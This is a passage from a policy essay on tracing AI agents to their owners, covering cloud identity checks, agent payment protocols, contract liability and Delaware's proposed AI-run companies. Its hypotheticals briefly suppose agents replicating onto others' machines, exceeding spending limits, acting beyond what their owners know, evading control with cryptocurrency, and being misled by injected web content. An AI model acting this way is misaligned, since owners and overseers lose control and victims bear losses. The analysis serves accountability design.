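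The proposal would deal with this by making US cloud providers responsible for their foreign resellers. Each reseller would need its own written identification procedures, and the department could demand a copy within ten business days. A provider that found a reseller without such procedures would have to end the relationship within 30 days, according to Slack and colleagues. These periods are reasonable for auditing a company but much too long for stopping an agent.

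It's also not obvious who counts as a reseller. The travel company rents computing power and uses it on Ana's behalf, but she can only ask for a trip and can't install software on its servers. Under the proposal's definition, the company is therefore an ordinary customer and nobody has to identify Ana. A coding agent that runs any program its user describes is a harder case, because the user can arguably run software they choose without renting a machine.

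#### Subagents behind a verified account

A cloud provider normally checks a customer's identity when they open an account. If the customer's agent then starts 17 subagents on 17 more machines, they all run under the same account and the provider does no new check. This is fine if all the subagents belong to the account holder. But if the account belongs to a company with a million customers, the provider can identify only the company, not the customer whose agent is running.

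An agent could also open a new account with its owner's details. If the cloud provider checks only the card and phone number, the agent could pass with genuine details even though the owner does not know the account exists.

#### Privately owned hardware

When someone runs an agent on their own computer, no host checks their identity. A good desktop computer can run a small model, and a much cheaper one can run an agent that contacts a model elsewhere. In the second case, the model provider has an account to look up, and in both cases the internet provider knows which customer has the connection. But someone else's agent may be using that customer's equipment, as in the story of the 17 copies.

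Restricted chips can also end up in private hands. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, based partly on the gap between Taiwan's recorded exports to China and China's recorded imports from Taiwan. They acknowledge that some of the gap comes from ordinary servers and from different ways of recording a shipment's origin. Even if their estimate is much too high, it suggests that checking cloud customers will miss a lot of computing power.

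### What a duty aimed at agents would add

A host usually cannot tell whether a customer is running an agent, and hosts should not be made to read their customers' data to find out, so the customer should have to declare it. Anyone who runs agents that act on outside systems would give the host the registry number of the owner of record. The host would then confirm with the registry that the number is valid and that the customer is entitled to use it. A false declaration would be an offence, much as giving a false name on a vehicle registration could be.

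To make messages traceable, the host would also need to record at least which account was using which machine and network address at what time. Where many customers share one address, it would also need to record the port number, which distinguishes their connections. It would not need to keep the contents of the messages. The two-year retention period in the Commerce Department's proposal would be a sensible starting point.

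A reseller would either pass its customer's registry number to the large cloud or keep the number and answer enquiries itself. Keeping the number lets the reseller withhold its customer list from a cloud that may also be its competitor, but this works only if the reseller replies. If it does not answer an urgent request within, say, an hour, the large cloud should be able to suspend the particular machine. Suspending the reseller's whole account would also shut down its other customers' work.

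For Daniel's agent, the trace would go as follows:

1. The police give the large cloud the network address and the time of the message.
2. The cloud finds that the machine belonged to the reseller's account, and forwards the request.
3. The reseller finds the customer account and its registry number.
4. The registry gives the police Daniel's name under its disclosure procedure.

If Daniel had not declared that he was running an agent, there would be no registry number at the third step, and the police would have only the details the reseller collected. The duty therefore needs to be backed by a basic identity check on everyone who rents a machine that can contact outside systems. A confirmed bank payment may be enough for a small account, while larger accounts, and any account that draws a credible complaint, may require identity documents.

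#### Cost

Slack and colleagues warn that the Commerce Department's proposal would bring bank-style regulation to cloud companies. Violators could face a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and wilful violators could go to prison. The department asked whether small businesses would find it harder to comply. A reseller with five employees doesn't have the compliance department that a large cloud company already has.

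A registry could reduce the cost by checking each owner once. Suppose ten million customers each use three hosts and a check costs €2. The total is €60 million if every host does its own check, but €20 million plus the cost of lookups if the hosts rely on one check by the registry. This saves money only if hosts are legally allowed to rely on the registry's result, because otherwise a cautious host will repeat the check to protect itself.

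The proposal would also exempt providers that have good procedures for detecting and responding to signs of abuse. This exemption would suit a host that can quickly stop a harmful agent. It is less suitable for an ownership registry, because the guesthouse still would not know who has its money after the agent was stopped.

#### Privacy

The Commerce Department's proposal would require hosts and resellers to keep sensitive records. A list of the internet addresses a customer connected from, with dates and times, can show where they live and when they travel. Some people, such as a journalist who runs a website for anonymous tips, have good reasons to rent a server without giving their name. The proposal would require safeguards such as encryption, but every host and reseller would still have its own collection of identity documents that thieves could steal.

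With a registry number, the host would not need the documents. The registry could give each host a different pseudonym for the customer, as in the identifier schemes for websites, and hold the name in escrow. The payment details may still reveal who the customer is, but a small reseller that holds only pseudonyms and card payment records is a much less attractive target than one that holds 50,000 passport scans.

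Gottheimer's bill would send some customers' identity verifications to intelligence agencies even if no one had complained about the customers' conduct. People would have less reason to avoid a registry that disclosed a name only after a specific complaint. The registry should be legally separate from the bill's reporting system, even if a host uses the same identity check for both.

#### Displacement to other countries

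If one country requires identity checks, some customers will rent in another. Ordinary servers are available almost anywhere, and distance hardly matters for an agent that sends messages. Honest customers may also leave if signing up with a foreign host is simpler.

The November rule reduces this problem for AI chips because it covers American technology in data centres in any country. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies even when the chip is part of a foreign-made product. BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, as Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. No country has similar control over the ordinary servers that can run most agents' software.

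The early response to the rule shows how quickly business can move. By 5 December, customers and suppliers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them overseas. These are reactions to a licence requirement that can end in refusal, and a simple identity check would probably drive away far fewer customers. But the sellers who stopped supplying any cloud with Chinese customers, whatever the size of the rental, show that companies may refuse a whole group when a mistake could be expensive. A duty aimed at agents should therefore protect a host that made a reasonable check and was deceived. (Whether a host should ever have to pay for an agent's harm is a separate question.)

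Hosts in other countries could join the same system voluntarily. A bank or hotel could then accept traffic from a participating host with few checks and ask for stronger proof from an agent running anywhere else. This would give hosts a commercial reason to check their customers even where the law did not require it. It would also put small foreign hosts at a disadvantage, so joining would have to be cheap. Services should still accept a properly signed message from a registered owner who runs an agent at home.

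## Checking identity when an agent pays or signs a contract

Payments are another useful place to check identity, because most people who can pay a hotel have already shown a bank who they are, and the recipient usually has too. When the guesthouse sent €400 to a new account, a bank had a duty to know who held that account, although Daniel may have paid the holder to lend it. How much of this information an investigator can use depends on how the agent pays.

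### Paying for a hotel by card

Visa's scheme for agents has two main parts. Visa Intelligent Commerce handles the payment, and the Trusted Agent Protocol lets shops recognise an agent. If the travel company uses both, Ana's agent could book the €240 room as follows:

1. The travel company joins the Visa Agent Registry Service, so that Visa can later check its agent's signature. An intermediary that enrols a company must supply its legal name, website, city, country and email address, according to Visa's developer instructions. It must also give a business number, such as a VAT number, or the company's details at a card-processing bank. A street address and a named contact are optional.
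2. Ana adds her card, and Visa replaces the card number with a substitute called a token. Her phone creates a passkey, a private key that she unlocks with her fingerprint or face. Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) explains that a passkey works for one combination of device and card. Ana's bank, which identified her when she opened her account, can demand a one-time code before it accepts the combination.
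3. Ana approves an instruction. The fields that Bank of America requires include a description, an expiry time, an amount above which to decline, and how and when somebody verified the user. Ana sets the amount at €300.
4. The agent visits the hotel's website and signs its request. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, can check the signature for the hotel. It fetches the agent's public key from Visa's directory, checks the expiry time, and rejects any one-time number it has seen recently. A tag shows whether the agent wants to browse or pay. The hotel can turn the agent away.
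5. The agent asks Visa for the payment details, and Visa checks its signature. The hotel then requests the money from Ana's bank, which can decline.
6. The agent reports the result. Ana's bank now has a record of the payment, Visa has her instruction and the company's registration, and the hotel has the booking.

Ana can still dispute the payment. Under EU law, her bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. She has a weaker case if the agent booked the wrong hotel for €240, because she approved spending up to €300. Similarly, under US debit card rules, if a customer gives somebody a card, that person's payments count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. It is unclear how this rule applies to software.

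Visa's registry is probably the closest thing in operation to an ownership registry for agents. It links an agent to a company, and Visa can stop accepting that company's agent. But it covers only agents that shop with Visa cards, and Visa runs it privately for its own purposes.

### Proving what the user agreed to

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on proving consent through signed permissions called mandates (*Agentic Payment Protocol*, v0.2). The hotel can check what the agent may buy in a checkout mandate, and the payment companies can check what it may spend in a payment mandate.

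If Ana will be in a meeting when the agent finds a room, she signs "open" mandates in advance. They contain her limits and the agent's public key. The screen on which she signs must run ordinary, predictable software, because a language model might misstate what she is approving. When the agent has chosen a room, the hotel sends a signed description of the booking. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for that booking, both containing the same value:

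checkout hash = H(signed booking)

The payment companies can use the hash to confirm that the payment belongs to this booking. The hotel checks the booking against Ana's limits and returns a signed receipt whether it accepts or refuses. If the hotel cannot tell whether the booking meets one of her limits, it can ask Ana to approve it directly, as AP2's *Flow Examples* explains.

AP2 also lets the travel company sign with its own key in place of Ana's. The mandate then proves only that the company vouched for her consent, and a dishonest or hacked company could invent that consent. For large payments, a registry should require the user's own key.

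Another weakness is that AP2 relies on the agent not to reuse an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so somebody else should enforce this rule. The company that supplies the card token could do so, because it sees every payment mandate and could keep a list of those already used.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), developed with Google, has a similar chain of signatures. The card provider signs a credential for Ana that lasts about a year. Ana signs a permission for her agent that lasts 24 hours to 30 days, and the agent's signature on the final purchase lasts about five minutes. Software can enforce limits on the amount, the merchant and the payee, but a product's brand, colour or size is only recorded as a description. Ana's request for a refundable room might therefore appear in the record without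 stopping the agent from booking a non-refundable one.

Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, says these records will help Mastercard's customers resolve disputes quickly and fairly. They should make it much easier to establish what Ana approved. But both specifications leave dispute handling to others, so neither determines who pays when a valid mandate leads to a bad purchase.

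### Paying from a cryptocurrency wallet

A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a private key that controls money recorded on a blockchain. Anyone, including an agent, can create one without showing identification. The best-known payment method designed for agents is x402, which the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released in 2025. It typically uses stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuer promises to exchange each one for a dollar.

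Suppose Ana's agent buys a list of hotel prices from a website for $0.05:

1. Ana buys stablecoins from an exchange, which verifies her identity, and moves them to the agent's wallet. If the wallet had received its money from another private wallet, nobody need have identified its owner.
2. The agent requests the list. The website replies with the standard web code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price, the currency and the address to pay.
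3. The agent signs a message authorising the payment:

   *m* = (sender, recipient, amount, start time, end time, one-time number)

The signature proves only that somebody used the wallet's key, not that Ana agreed to the purchase. The website, or a payment service working for it, then checks the signature and the balance. Either can refuse the payment. Coinbase's own service also screens transactions for links to sanctions. The service then submits the payment to the blockchain, and the website sends the list. Ana's bank cannot reverse the payment, so she would have to ask the seller for a refund.

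The blockchain publicly records the two addresses, the amount and the time, but usually not what the agent bought. The exchange could give police Ana's name, but in other cases police may only be able to trace the payment to a wallet whose owner is unknown.

A payment can carry better proof that the user consented. AP2 offers sample software for making an x402 purchase while the user is absent, which suggests that the same AP2 mandates could accompany both card and stablecoin payments.

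### Which schemes are in use

| Scheme | What it adds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce and Trusted Agent Protocol | Registered agents, card tokens and signed requests | In use |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Registered agents, card tokens and signed requests | In use |
| Verifiable Intent | A signed record of the user's consent | Draft 0.1; Mastercard planned to add it to Agent Pay |
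| AP2 | Mandates and receipts | Version 0.2; standards work continues |
| x402 | Stablecoin payments over the web | In use |

In July, Visa (2026) announced live purchases by agents at independent European merchants, including the travel site lastminute.com. More than 30 card issuers took part, and every transaction used a passkey. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that by late October Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double within months. Neither figure measures how many purchases agents make. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that Mastercard's new partnership with OpenAI includes Agent Pay.

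Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The Alliance is using contributions from Google and Mastercard as the starting point for a shared standard. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group. For now, the mandates are optional for shops. In UCP, the shopping protocol that AP2 was designed to work with, they apply only if both the business and the agent's platform support them, according to *AP2 Mandates*.

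### When an agent's contract binds its owner

Software could form contracts long before language models existed. Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract cannot be challenged merely because software made it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. A signature or registry entry can help prove that the action is attributable to that person.

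The AI agent is not itself a party. CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's view that courts will probably ask whether the deployer authorised the agent's conduct. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the harm on the AI. A court must still decide which person or company is responsible.

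Who is bound by Ana's booking depends partly on whom the travel company says it represents. If the company books in Ana's name with her permission, the contract is normally between Ana and the hotel. If it books in its own name without mentioning a customer, the hotel can usually hold the company to the contract. An agent's signed request should therefore state whom the agent is acting for.

#### When the agent exceeds its instructions

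Suppose the agent ignores Ana's €600 limit and agrees to pay €750. In agency law, an agent who exceeds private instructions can still bind the principal if the principal's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the agent had authority. A court could apply the same reasoning to software. If Ana or the travel company presented the agent to the hotel as able to book rooms, and the hotel had no way of knowing about the limit, one of them would probably have to honour the booking, leaving the two to settle the extra €150 between themselves.

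The result should be different if the hotel received a mandate with a €600 limit, because it could hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent was allowed to spend €750. Signed limits therefore protect owners even when a seller fails to enforce them. They also protect the hotel when the agent stays within them, since Ana would find it hard to deny a permission she had signed.

Courts are reluctant to cancel automated deals just because the price was wrong. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that a trading platform had no right to reverse trades in which programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The judges looked at what the programmer of the winning side's software had known, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. This test may be harder to apply to an AI agent, because nobody may have written or foreseen the strategy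 it used.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, if the software gave them no chance to correct the error. This would help a traveller who typed 11 rooms instead of 1, but probably not Ana if her own agent made the mistake.

A user's valid permission does not oblige a shop to deal with an agent. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to customers' Amazon accounts, although the customers had asked it to. According to CPI, the court found that the agent also needed Amazon's permission. The case had reached an appeals court by June. If the ruling stands, a large shop could still shut out an agent whose owner has been verified.

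### Requiring identification for larger payments

Hadfield and colleagues propose stricter identification for more consequential actions, such as opening a bank account. They compare this to the rules for humans, who need identification to open an account but not to pay in cash. No country appears to require an agent identifier for payments above a set amount.

The mechanism would not be hard to build. Proof's *x401*, for example, specifies how a website can require proof of identity before continuing with a request. Choosing the threshold is harder. It should apply to an owner's combined payments, as should a spending exemption from registration. A shop could add up these payments over, say, a month if all of the owner's agents used the same pseudonym there. An agent could still stay below a €1,000 threshold by spreading €10,000 over 11 shops, and only a bank or payment network would be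 likely to notice.

A threshold based on size also misses small frauds. Daniel's scam took €400, well below €1,000. It would make sense to require an identifier the first time an agent asks to send money to a new account, whatever the amount, and to skip the check for later small payments to that account.

### Freezing an agent's money

Hadfield and colleagues also suggest procedures for freezing accounts known to be linked to rogue agents. If an agent pays by card, the bank or network can cancel the agent's token and leave Ana's physical card working. A bank account already has an identified holder, so agents without an owner are mainly a problem with cryptocurrency wallets.

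Some wallets can be frozen in practice. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can block an address from sending or receiving it. Nobody has that power over bitcoin, because no company issues it. An issuer also has to act quickly, because a blockchain that adds a block every two seconds adds 900 in half an hour, which gives an agent plenty of time to exchange its stablecoins for something else.

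The lack of an agent identifier should not by itself justify freezing a wallet, since most wallets belong to people who may never have used an agent. A fairer rule would require credible evidence that an agent had caused harm and a failed attempt to reach its owner. The first freeze could last a few days, with a quick way for somebody to prove ownership and contest the freeze. Extending it should require approval from a court or regulator.

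### Training models to avoid cryptocurrency

Hadfield and colleagues think extending know-your-customer rules across the whole economy would be burdensome. They suggest developers could instead train agents to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly authorises it.

The version that depends on human authorisation seems easier to apply. "Regulated" is an awkward category because a stablecoin may have a regulated issuer while the wallet holding it has no identified owner. Asking for authorisation would also let Ana's agent buy its $0.05 list once she approved a small budget.

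Training can reduce accidental misuse, but it would not stop Daniel, who could download a model and train the refusal out of it. A malicious web page might also cause an agent to act as if its owner had agreed. The wallet's software should therefore also enforce the rule by requiring the owner's passkey for payments above a set amount.

### Would strict rules push agents towards cryptocurrency?

Hadfield and colleagues warn that tight restrictions could drive agents to less regulated financial systems. They don't test this, and there seems to be little direct evidence about agents. The likely effect depends on what the agent is buying and whether its owner wants to stay hidden.

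Ordinary shoppers probably have little reason to switch. Most hotels take cards, and few take stablecoins directly. If a one-time identity check cost Ana €2 and converting money to a stablecoin cost 1%, she would pay more to convert the money for her €240 room (€2.40) than to have her identity checked. But if a rule made her approve every payment on her phone, she would lose much of the benefit of having an agent, and could well switch to a wallet.

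Very small payments are moving to stablecoins for a different reason, which is card fees. At a typical online fee of 2.9% plus $0.30, the website would pay about $0.30 to collect $0.05. Agents will look for another way to make these purchases even if card payments require no identification. Some of this business may stay with familiar companies. Mastercard and the blockchain company Alchemy launched a payment option for agents in September, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026).

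The objection is strongest for criminals and for agents that nobody controls. They can use cryptocurrency to buy servers and data, which may be all an agent needs to keep running. Investigators can often use the public record of transactions to trace the money but not to recover it. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. A month later, its chief executive reported that about 89% was still traceable but only about 3.5% had been frozen. The hackers were human, but an agent could move money at least as quickly.

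Criminals already have good reasons to avoid cards, so relaxing the card rules would do little to bring them back. Identity checks would be more useful where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money or used to rent computers. The best way to keep honest owners from switching to payment methods with weaker checks is to make identification easy. Owners would be checked once, when they register, and could then approve a budget in advance and use the same proof of consent for cards and stablecoins.

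## Registering a company that agents run

When Ana's agent books a room, the contract binds Ana or the travel company, because the law does not treat software as a party. Some legal scholars and officials in Delaware would let people register a company for agents to run. The company would be responsible for everything its agents did with its credentials. A hotel would then need to identify only the company, however many copies and subagents had worked on the booking.

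### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues call their version an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It would be a legal person, which means only that it could own property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name, as ordinary companies do. Humans would own it and AI agents would manage it. The owners would have to disclose their identities, which many US states do not require for limited liability companies (LLCs), a common form for small American businesses. A national register would list each A-corp's number, owners and public keys.

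Suppose the travel company puts €20,000 into an A-corp and lets its booking agents run it. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it was signed with the A-corp's master key or a token derived from it. If a subagent with the right token mistakenly signed for 11 rooms, the A-corp would owe the hotel for all 11. The A-corp could not escape liability by showing that the subagent was acting outside its job, as an employer sometimes can with an employee, because the law would recognise only the A-corp.

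The signature rule works well for contracts but less well for harm outside them. Under Arbel and colleagues' rule, an action without an A-corp's signature does not legally count as the A-corp's. A scammer's agent would leave the signature off, and the victim would have to trace the agent through its host or the payment. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them, with penalties for either that fails to do so.

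The owners would have limited liability, so the travel company would normally lose no more than the €20,000 it had put in. Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay more would have little deterrent effect when they could not practicably have prevented the harm, and that limited liability would encourage people to register. They are open to expanding owners' liability, or removing the limit, if it proves too generous.

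### Would competition make the agents coherent?

Arbel and colleagues also predict that A-corps would sort agents into units with consistent goals, which is what they mean by thick identity. Agents need money and computing power to act, and they would hold both through an A-corp. A court could take those assets if the A-corp caused harm, so the agent with the master key would have a reason to give broad powers only to agents that shared its goals.

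In one example, one instance is instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul instance holds the key, it might let the Copenhagen instance research car services to the airport, and trust it with more only after it had proved reliable. If an agent gave its key to a rival, the rival would soon spend the A-corp's money on its own goals. A-corps that made such mistakes would run out of money, leaving those whose agents worked towards the same goals.

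This is a prediction, supported by economic theory and a comparison with human firms. Arbel and colleagues' simulation does not show groups of agents organising themselves into coherent companies. In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt gives a reason to doubt the prediction, arguing that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

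The prediction also assumes that agents have a stake in the A-corp's future. A subagent that exists for four minutes to book a hotel may have none, since its task will be over long before a court takes any money. Long-lived managers are more likely to have one, but their human owner can still interfere. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could take out all the money and close the A-corp. An owner could also keep a badly run A-corp alive by adding money. Whether an A-corp survived would therefore be weak evidence of how well its agents worked together.

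Selection could also be slow, and expensive for everyone else. Suppose 1,000 A-corps start trading, 500 of them badly organised, and 10% of the badly organised ones fail each month. After a year, about 141 of the 500 remain and 359 have failed, some of them after losing other people's money. If owners also form 50 new badly organised A-corps every month, there will always be about 500, because the new ones replace the ones that fail.

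Even if the prediction is right, coherent agents might still break the law. A group that cooperated well on a profitable fraud would survive as long as the profits exceeded the penalties.

Real businesses run by agents could provide some evidence. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires employees. That experiment tests how much of a shop an AI can manage. To test the prediction, researchers could give many groups of agents their own budgets and fine only half of the groups for causing harm. If the fined groups were no more careful about sharing keys than the others and caused just as much harm, the argument from incentives would look weak.

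An A-corp could still serve as an ownership record if the prediction failed, because tracing its owners requires only thin identity.

### Werbach's three tiers

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a voluntary register with three levels, so that an owner who accepts more obligations gets more in return.

Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system. Standard registration turns the agent into what Werbach calls a "legal-governance object", with defined attributes and legal protections. These protections draw on company law. Limited liability gives owners a reason to register, and courts can set it aside in cases of abuse.

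Full registration requires the owner to post a surety bond, which guarantees money for people with valid claims. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain, would manage the bond. The owner must also adopt a Ricardian contract for settling disputes. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, explains that such a contract ties ordinary legal wording to data a computer can read, and reports that two companies, ClawBank and Shodai, said a pair of incorporated AI agents had negotiated and signed one.

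If Ana's agent had full registration and failed to pay for a €240 room, the hotel could claim the money from the bond instead of suing. The program could release the payment automatically, but it could not check whether the room had been as described, so the contract would still have to name somebody to decide that. The bond would also have to be large enough to cover every claim on it. A €10,000 bond would cover 41 unpaid rooms at that price.

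Werbach expects registration to give insurers the information they need, and insurance to attract more registrations, without a government mandate. That may work for agents whose customers can insist on a bond. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary registration would not be enough, partly because a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle could not choose a registered one. They also prefer ordinary databases to blockchains, since an A-corp is meant to let the state govern agents and know who owns them.

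### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The Delaware General Assembly's *HJR 7* (2025), a resolution the governor signed in July 2025, directs the state's AI commission to work with the Secretary of State on a "regulatory sandbox" for AI agents. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which businesses can test a product with some rules relaxed. The resulting draft bill, the Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June and would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

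#### Who could form one

Each AIC would have one owner, called its member. The draft's section on AICs allows the member to be a person or an entity, as press accounts say. But the sandbox section limits applicants to entities organised in Delaware, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. The sandbox rules take priority, so during the trial Daniel would first have to form a Delaware company and make that company the member.

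The AIC's public certificate would name its member but might not identify a human owner, because the member could be an LLC, and Delaware does not require an LLC's founding certificate to name its owners. The draft bars one AIC from owning another but does not require a named human at the top of the ownership chain. The application would give the state some names and any criminal convictions of key staff, but the state would keep it confidential.

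#### What the humans would do

An AI agent would manage the business and keep a signed record of every action. The member would choose the agent, provide the money and confirm under oath that it could shut the agent down. If the AIC lost its agent, the member would run the business itself and appoint another agent within 30 days. The member would also owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care.

A human contact could represent the member. The AIC's registered agent, the human or firm that receives legal papers for the company, would keep the contact's details. The registered agent would need a staffed office in Delaware and more than 50 clients that were not AICs.

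The draft also counters a defense an AIC might raise in court, that nobody knew or intended what its software would do. A court would presume that the AIC knew any fact its agent possessed or could derive from its training, and that the agent intended the consequences a sensible person would have foreseen.

#### What the other side would learn

Before dealing with a customer or supplier, an AIC would have to give the member's name and contact details, its registration number and the expected end date of the trial. It would also have to explain the limits on liability, how to complain, and that the state does not endorse the product.

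These rules would help a hotel negotiating with an AIC, but not a stranger the AIC harmed outside any deal. The draft is also unclear about consumers. It allows testing only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, a term that excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell to a hotel but not to Ana. Other provisions mention consumer protection complaints, so this may be a drafting mistake.

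A larger problem is that the register would hold no public key. The draft lists what an AIC's founding certificate must contain and forbids anything else. An impostor could send a hotel a message with a genuine AIC's name and registration number, and the hotel would have no registered key to verify the message. Delaware could fix this by adding one field to the certificate.

#### Money and supervision

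An AIC would have to be "adequately capitalized". Among other things, this means that it could pay its debts as they fell due and that

total assets > liabilities + minimum capital

cash and similar assets ≥ minimum capital

The liabilities include debts that may never arise, such as a pending legal claim. The Secretary of State would set the minimum. If that minimum were $50,000, an AIC with $200,000 in assets and $160,000 in liabilities would fail the test, because it would need more than $210,000 in assets. The member would have to add money when the AIC fell short. The AIC could buy insurance for liability connected with being a member, but the draft does not require it to.

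A committee would decide who could take part, normally within 30 days. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the chief justice of the state's Supreme Court. The committee could exempt a participant from particular state rules, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. The Secretary of State could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC to dissolve. The participant could appeal to the committee, but could not seek the usual judicial review of an agency's decision.

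Each test could last up to 24 months. Participants would keep their records for at least two years after they left the sandbox, but some claims against a dissolved AIC could begin up to three years after it published notice of its closure. A victim who sued in the third year might find that the evidence was gone.

#### Where the bill stands

Delaware has not enacted any of this. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked the state's governor for documents about the plan, including safety assessments and details of industry involvement. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. On 19 November Quinn reported that nobody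 had yet introduced the bill. Its sponsors were expected to do so in 2027. Because the bill creates a tax, three-fifths of the members of each chamber would have to vote for it.

### Shifting losses to an empty company

The most serious objection to all these plans is that an owner could keep the profits and leave the losses in a company that can't cover them. Suppose an agent can earn $5,000 by taking a shortcut that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $10,000, twice what the shortcut earns. But if the company has only $10,000 to lose, its expected loss is $100, so the shortcut is still profitable for the company. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called Delaware's proposed protection for owners excessively generous and said its justification was underdeveloped, according to TechSpot.

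Courts can already address some of this by "piercing the corporate veil", which means making owners pay a company's debts personally. According to Arbel and colleagues, the usual grounds are that the owners gave the company too little money, mixed its assets with their own, or used it to hide a fraud. Limited liability also does not protect people from the consequences of their own conduct. If Daniel told the agent to run the scam, or negligently built an agent that harmed somebody, the victim could sue him directly. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be stricter with A-corps than with ordinary companies, because agents are hard to understand and new A-corps would be easy to create.

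However, piercing the veil is an unreliable remedy. In a 1991 study, the law professor Robert Thompson found that courts had pierced the veil in about 40% of roughly 1,600 reported American decisions, and less often in cases about injuries than in cases about broken contracts. The guesthouse will not pay for such a lawsuit to recover €400.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft would protect a member from liability for the AIC's actions if the AIC had adequate capital at the time. The protection would not apply if the member used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or allowed business that they knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. "Wilful" also covers violations that the person should have recognised.

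The rule about adding money could matter more than any of these exceptions. Suppose an AIC has enough capital when its agent causes $1 million in damage. The member is not liable for the damage simply because it owns the AIC. But the court's judgment leaves the AIC with far more debt than assets, and the member must add capital as necessary to keep it adequately funded, a duty that a creditor can enforce. On this reading, the member would end up paying for the damage and would have little limited liability left. The drafters probably did not intend this, but unless they clarify the text, a court would have to decide how to read it.

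Either way, a victim may be able to collect only from the member. If the member is an LLC, its own owners have limited liability too, so the victim might have to overcome the limited liability of two companies to collect from a human. The draft would require an applicant to prove that it has adequate capital when it applies, but does not clearly require it to keep that capital. A safer law would require a named human behind every layer of ownership and a bond that the owner could not withdraw.

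Cheap formation makes the problem worse, because an owner could start a new company whenever the old one ran into trouble. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees and capital requirements would discourage this, and point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But a scammer, unlike AT&T, has no reputation to protect. Delaware's draft is stricter here than ordinary company law. It would charge each AIC $1,000 a year in tax and require a separate application for each product an applicant wanted to test. A permanent system without a committee to approve each company would need some other check, such as refusing new registrations to owners who had left earlier victims unpaid.

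### Competition between jurisdictions

Lynn LoPucki, an American law professor, has argued that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime. LoPucki also worried that they would move to whichever jurisdiction had the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues reply that businesses would prefer to deal with companies they could sue, and that a large country could refuse access to its markets and computing power. These pressures would probably work on a company that needs an American bank account, but they would do less to stop an agent that rents a cheap server abroad and takes payment in cryptocurrency.

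The same worry applies to American states. Corporate taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and TechSpot relays a report that the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had highlighted the fees that AICs could generate. Patibanda-Sanchez argued for AICs in Fortune (2026) with John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Norm Ai sells AI compliance software and is helping to build the framework. These interests are a reason for somebody else to judge whether the trial has worked, though they do not make the plan a bad one.

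Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay argue that if the US offers no accountable form for such businesses, they will move offshore, onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. Some may not need to leave. According to The Next Web, a 2023 paper in *Science* that Nay co-wrote argued that several states' laws already don't clearly stop an AI from running a company. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise organisations governed by software through a blockchain. If an owner can already put an agent in charge of an anonymous LLC, the new form has to offer something better, or the state has to prohibit that arrangement. Delaware would offer clearer limits on liability and exemptions from some rules, which are likely to attract some owners but less likely to attract those who most want to hide.

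### Whether agents need a new legal entity

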